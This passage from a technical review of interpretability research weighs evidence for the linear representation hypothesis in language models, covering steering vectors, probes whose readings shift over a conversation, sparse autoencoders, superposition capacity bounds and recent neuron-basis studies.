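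To defend the hypothesis, critics of Hewitt's experiments would need to define in advance, using activations, which vectors it covers. The definition would have to exclude Hewitt's vectors and include ordinary feature vectors, and the vectors it includes would have to scale and add. To answer these critics, Hewitt would have to show that ordinary text produces activations like the steered ones, or that vectors taken from ordinary text fail in the same way.

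### Why a straight path can jump

Addition predicts some of the results on curved steering, even though they may look like failures of addition. Halfway along the straight path from Tuesday to Friday, the activation vector is half of Tuesday's plus half of Friday's. If vectors add, both days are weakly present there, so a model that switches from one to the other without passing through Wednesday is behaving as addition predicts. If the days lay on a perfectly flat circle, the halfway vector would point between Wednesday and Thursday, at 22% of the normal length. The jump from Tuesday to Friday therefore suggests that the days occupy more than two dimensions.

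*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model's predictions followed a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line towards the representation for a mean of 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. An equal mixture of the two distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224. Steering along the curve moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

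Straight steering can thus blend two values when the researcher wanted an intermediate one. We would expect a blend if directions scale and add, so the unrelated words that sometimes appeared along the straight path are better evidence of a nonlinear response. The practical advice to follow the curve still holds, and *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds its curved method most effective where the activations curve most.

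### Directions over a conversation

A direction is of little use for monitoring if its meaning changes during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate factual from false answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included training examples in which the user had declared "opposite day", so that the probes would not just track which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model's character praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

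After the conversation, the probe still rated factual answers above false ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but the order reversed on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on the general ones. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the ratings switched each time it changed roles. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect.

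The same probe still worked for general questions in the same conversation, so the direction had probably not moved. Instead, the model placed particular statements at different points along it. The feature may be something like "true according to the character I am playing". That would fit the hypothesis, but a lie detector that assumes the direction means "true" would be unreliable.

Steering gave less consistent results. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, read just before the answer, and steering along it made the model more likely to say "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras, but the effect did not reverse after a conversation about consciousness. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found that, for several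 concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt could make steering fail.

A reversed effect shows that later layers use the vector differently in different contexts, but the model may still store the feature along the same direction. In the Othello model, changing a disc from the current player's to the opponent's makes it white on black's turn and black on white's turn, although ownership and turn both have fixed directions. A language model might similarly combine "yes" with the role it is playing. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that they steered at a different position in the text from the one they probed, so the experiment does not test the directions their probes found.

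### What the model writes

A vector can steer a concept without being the vector the model itself adds to its activations for that concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for 53 mathematical concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model. On texts unrelated to the concepts, steering with a concept's vector moved the concept in the intended direction in 48 cases. If the model added these same vectors to its activations, subtracting a general concept's vector from a text about a more specific one should have lowered a readout of the general concept. Instead, the readout rose to between 28 and 209 times its usual standard deviation. Values that extreme also suggest that the intervention pushed the activations outside their ordinary range.

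A probe that reads a feature doesn't reveal the direction the model writes either. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert every probe into a steering vector consistently under all linear changes of axes.

Better evidence about writing comes from individual neurons. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed output vector multiplied by its activation, so its contribution scales exactly, and the contributions of several neurons add. The architecture guarantees this, but not that the output vector has a stable meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested that by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both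 for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

These results favour linear writing only for individual neurons. A feature such as negative sentiment may involve many neurons, and a different set could activate when the feature is stronger. Their combined output would then change direction, even though each neuron's output still scaled along its own fixed direction.

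### A test on unmodified runs

To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure scaling and addition before changing anything. They could write matched texts that vary in two features, such as negative sentiment and formality, with several strengths of each, then run the model normally and average its activations over many texts of each kind. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) obtain vectors in a similar way, by comparing activations for inputs with and without an instruction.

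For scaling, the difference from a neutral text should keep its direction as the sentiment gets stronger. For addition, the quantity

h(both) − h(negative) − h(formal) + h(neither)

should be close to zero, where each h is an average activation vector. Chance differences between texts of the same kind would set the margin of error.

The researchers would then add the measured vectors, scaled to lengths that had occurred, to the activations for neutral texts, and compare the effect with that of changing the text itself. They should record log-odds for both the intended and unrelated behaviours. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) has a suitable multiple-choice format. Each question has one option that fits both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one that fits neither.

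The same recordings would show whether ordinary texts produce activations like those created by steering with Hewitt's vectors. If they did so at all four lengths, and those texts showed the four matching behaviours, the model would be using length to distinguish unrelated features. Scaling would then fail for the activations the model produces as well as for how it responds to them. If the steered activations were far from any ordinary ones, the experiment would still be a reason for caution about steering, but it would provide little evidence about the model's own features.

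Researchers have to fix the scale of a feature's strength before testing whether its vector grows in proportion to that strength. Otherwise, any vector that steadily lengthens as the feature gets stronger can be made to look proportional by renumbering the strengths. Renumbering can't remove a change in direction, so a change in direction would be stronger evidence against proportional scaling.

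## Whether real features are sparse enough for the proofs

The proof for recurrent networks and the results on how many features a layer can hold all assume that few features are active at once, but they differ greatly in how few. The table compares them for a layer of d = 4,096 neurons and m = 1,000,000 features, using natural logarithms and dropping constants:

| Result | Features that may be active | For this layer |
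|---|---|---|
| Scaling in a ReLU recurrent network | One non-zero value in the whole memory window | 1 per window |
| Linear reading of every combination | On the order of √(d / log m) per input | About 17 |
| Nonlinear decoding of every combination | On the order of d / log m per input | About 300 |

The last two rows are rough estimates from solving the bounds in Garg and colleagues for k. The full expression for nonlinear decoding contains log(m/k) instead of log m, which raises the estimate from 300 to about 545. For linear reading, the constants lower the limit. With an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction guarantees correct readings for only four active features in a layer of this size. Vompa's guarantee, which covers a typical combination of active features instead of every combination, allows 26 with a 1% chance of failure.

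Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where k is on the order of log m, which is about 14 here.

### Counting active features

Researchers can't count a language model's active features directly, so they count the active directions in a sparse autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions, and in each one fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token. If 300 of 34 million features are active, and constants are dropped again, reading every combination linearly would take about 1.6 million neurons, far more than a layer has in any published model. Nonlinear decoding would take about 3,500 neurons.

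This comparison understates how well linear reading can work, because it counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one. With random directions, the typical error in a reading is the square root of S/d, where S is the sum of the squares of the other features' values. Suppose 10 other features have the value 1 and 290 have the value 0.1. Then S is 10 + 2.9 = 12.9, so the 300 features interfere about as much as 13 features with the value 1. Linear probes could therefore work well on most texts, even without a guarantee for every combination of features.

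The count also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. In the common top-k design, the autoencoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers fix the number of active features by choosing k. Lee, Davies and colleagues point out in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) that no theory determines the right k. Other designs penalise active features, so the count depends on the strength of the penalty. On artificial data, researchers can check which setting recovers the true features, but they can't do this for a language model because its true features are unknown.

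Lee, Davies and colleagues propose choosing the number of active features separately for each token. If feature directions are nearly at right angles, the squared length of an activation vector is close to the sum of the squared feature values, just as the values 3 and 4 give a vector of length 5. Their autoencoder keeps just enough features for that sum to match the squared length. It rebuilds activations about as well as top-k designs, without requiring anyone to set k.

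A vector's length doesn't determine how many features are active. A vector of length 5 could contain one feature with the value 5 or 25 features with the value 1. The accompanying theorem allows the squared length to differ from the sum of the squared feature values by up to ε(h − 1) times that sum, where h is the number of directions and ε is the largest overlap between any two. In superposition, there are more directions than neurons, so some list of non-zero values cancels to the zero vector, and ε(h − 1) has to be at least 1. The theorem then puts no upper limit on the feature values.

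### A memory window of text

The recurrent proof allows only one non-zero value in the whole memory window. With 300 active features per token and a window of 21 tokens, the window contains 6,300. At the tolerance used earlier, 0.001, the network may receive about one non-zero value every 470 steps. Text with 300 active features per token has about 140,000 times that rate.

A sparser autoencoder would not close the gap. Even one active feature per token is 470 times too many.

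Nor is it enough for a particular feature to be rare. Academic citations may appear only once in thousands of tokens, but the derivation requires the rest of the hidden state to be empty as well. The theorem therefore suits inputs that are silent most of the time, such as a record of rare events, and doesn't describe a network that reads ordinary text. (Layers like Gated DeltaNet don't need it, since they update their state linearly for a given text.)

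### Features that occur together

These limits also don't account for features that tend to appear together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how such correlations change superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. For each run of 20 lines or paragraphs, they made a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared. They then trained Elhage and colleagues' small network to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million such lists. The true features are known in this set-up, and their correlations come from real text.

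When features are correlated, interference can help. Suppose two features always have the same value x, and a single neuron stores both with the weight 1/√2. The neuron's activation is √2 x, and reading it with the same weights gives x for each feature. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other one. The reading is linear and exact no matter how often the features appear. But if one feature appeared alone with the value 1, both readings would be 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

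A linear readout can also be exact in larger layers whenever the feature values vary in no more dimensions than the layer has neurons. Shi and colleagues' rule that a linear readout must lose some variance applies only to uncorrelated features. Feature values in real text come close enough to the dimension limit for helpful interference to matter, but not close enough for exact readings. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the remaining error.

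The overlapping arrangement also needs smaller weights. If each of 10,000 words has a vector of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000. If the data is instead projected onto its 1,000 directions of greatest variation, the total is only 1,000. Prieto and colleagues therefore expected networks to learn the overlapping arrangement when they had few neurons or were trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

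The results from trained networks were consistent with this. With 200 neurons, words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons, but weight decay restored them. With 1,000 neurons, the twelve months formed a circle. Principal component analysis of the raw word counts gave the same circle, so it comes from the text itself. A separate test used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. ReLU networks with fewer than six neurons arranged the features in a circle, networks with six to ten neurons arranged them in opposite pairs, and a network with twelve gave each feature its own direction.

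Elhage and colleagues had found the reverse, that correlated features took directions at right angles to each other when there was room. Prieto and colleagues explain that every direction of variation mattered in the earlier data, so giving two correlated features overlapping directions would have made them indistinguishable.

Like the earlier toy model, this network stores features linearly by design, so it can't show whether features have directions. But it suggests that bounds that assume features are unrelated are too pessimistic for familiar combinations. They may also be too optimistic for unusual ones, because a passage about December may register as slightly about Christmas even when it has nothing to do with Christmas.

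### Features that persist

Features also last from one token to the next; for example, a text in French usually stays in French. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this persistence in two pretrained language models by approximating a token's activation vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for earlier tokens. With 500 tokens of context, the sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random vectors would account for about 12%.

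They also found that activations varied in more dimensions at later positions in a text. In an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant over time, the number of dimensions hardly changed. If k features are active and each can vary in strength, the activation vectors close to a given one fill k dimensions, so the growth suggests that k rises as a text goes on. The evidence is indirect because features that are only on or off add no such dimensions. But if k does rise, no single value of k describes a model, and a layer could be within the limits for linear reading at the start of a document and outside them later.

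A standard sparse autoencoder could easily hide such growth. Its training loss adds up a separate term for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent and that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. They also prove that if the number of dimensions in which activations vary near some point is at least the number of features the autoencoder may use at once, an accurate autoencoder has to switch between different sets of features for neighbouring points.

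The recurrent proof's condition is even stricter when non-zero inputs tend to cluster in time. Suppose that after a non-zero input, each later input in a 21-step window has an 80% chance of being non-zero. The general bound for dependent inputs then allows a non-zero input only about once in 168,000 steps, compared with once in 460 for independent inputs.

Lubana and colleagues' own method splits each activation vector into a part predictable from the context and a new part orthogonal to it, and assumes independence only for the new part. This split is closer to how a recurrent network works, where the input at each step adds to what the state already holds. But nearly every token adds something new, so the new part doesn't stay at zero for the long stretches that the proof requires either.

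### Whether features outnumber neurons

Superposition is necessary only if a network has more features than neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

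Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of the new version's were. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks used neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not pack unrelated concepts together. This is the most direct challenge to the toy models, in which networks with too few neurons pack unrelated features together when the features are sparse.

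The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

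Better tools probably explain part of the difference, but so does the definition of a job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one concept that grew, but a stricter reader might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations are included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also wrote a short description of each neuron they tested and gave it to another model, which predicted with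 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. If so, sparsity alone is not a reason to prefer autoencoder features to neurons.

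Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once, which is also evidence about superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that served two unrelated features needing different outputs would write both every time it was active. Such cases made up about 1% of the sample or less, which is hard to reconcile with heavy mixing of outputs. The finding is weaker evidence about inputs, because a neuron like the one that adds "John" can respond to unrelated texts and still count as writing one concept.

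Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. So even when neurons are readable, facts usually don't have their own neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That would make sense if harmfulness were a direction spread over several neurons, although the labels give classifiers an advantage anyway.

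### How many neurons a token needs

A neuron can have a clear meaning without being rarely active. In a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The totals for the four families of ordinary, or dense, models cover all layers:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
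|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, compared with the limits of about 17 and 300 in the first table.

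If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron matters on 21.5% of tokens. That seems far too often for a neuron with a narrow function, such as the Titanic neuron Cammarata describes. Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons they studied had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of activations. The difference could come from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sorts the tokens before the neurons process them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method replaced the router's sorting.

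Goodfire's sparsity test also left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the same model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. But a high count of active neurons does not refute the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that claim.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

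### What would remain of the hypothesis

If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right, the linear representation hypothesis holds in its simplest form for many features in the layers of neurons, because each of these features has its own axis and doesn't interfere with the others. The capacity bounds would not matter in those layers, and there would be much less need for sparse autoencoders.

The residual stream is different because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In the largest Gemma 3, about 1.3 million neurons write to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, or roughly 250 neurons per dimension. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the stream but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the drawbacks of correcting the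 errors would probably outweigh the gains, and that compression is more necessary in the stream. Linsefors also cites a result in which splitting a model's weights into separate components yielded fewer active components than neurons.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still regard neurons as mixtures of features, but their main concern would remain even with a perfect list of features. Features in different layers affect each other through the narrow stream, so the weights can connect two unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A model's weights would therefore be hard to read even if every neuron had one meaning.

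The neuron counts also suggest that the stream does not keep every neuron's output separately readable. Suppose the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a token all wrote vectors of equal length in random directions. By the last layer, the interference on a reading of any one neuron would typically be √(286,000 / 5,376) ≈ 7 times the size of the signal. The model predicts text well, so either a few outputs must be much stronger than the rest or many neurons must write along shared directions. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts points to shared directions. A feature in the stream would then correspond to a group of neurons, and there could be fewer features than neurons even where there are more features than dimensions.

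Recurrent networks would still need superposition even if their neurons were clean, because the hidden state has to hold inputs from many time steps in a fixed number of neurons. Clean neurons also wouldn't affect Sharma's single-input theorem, which doesn't depend on whether features outnumber neurons.
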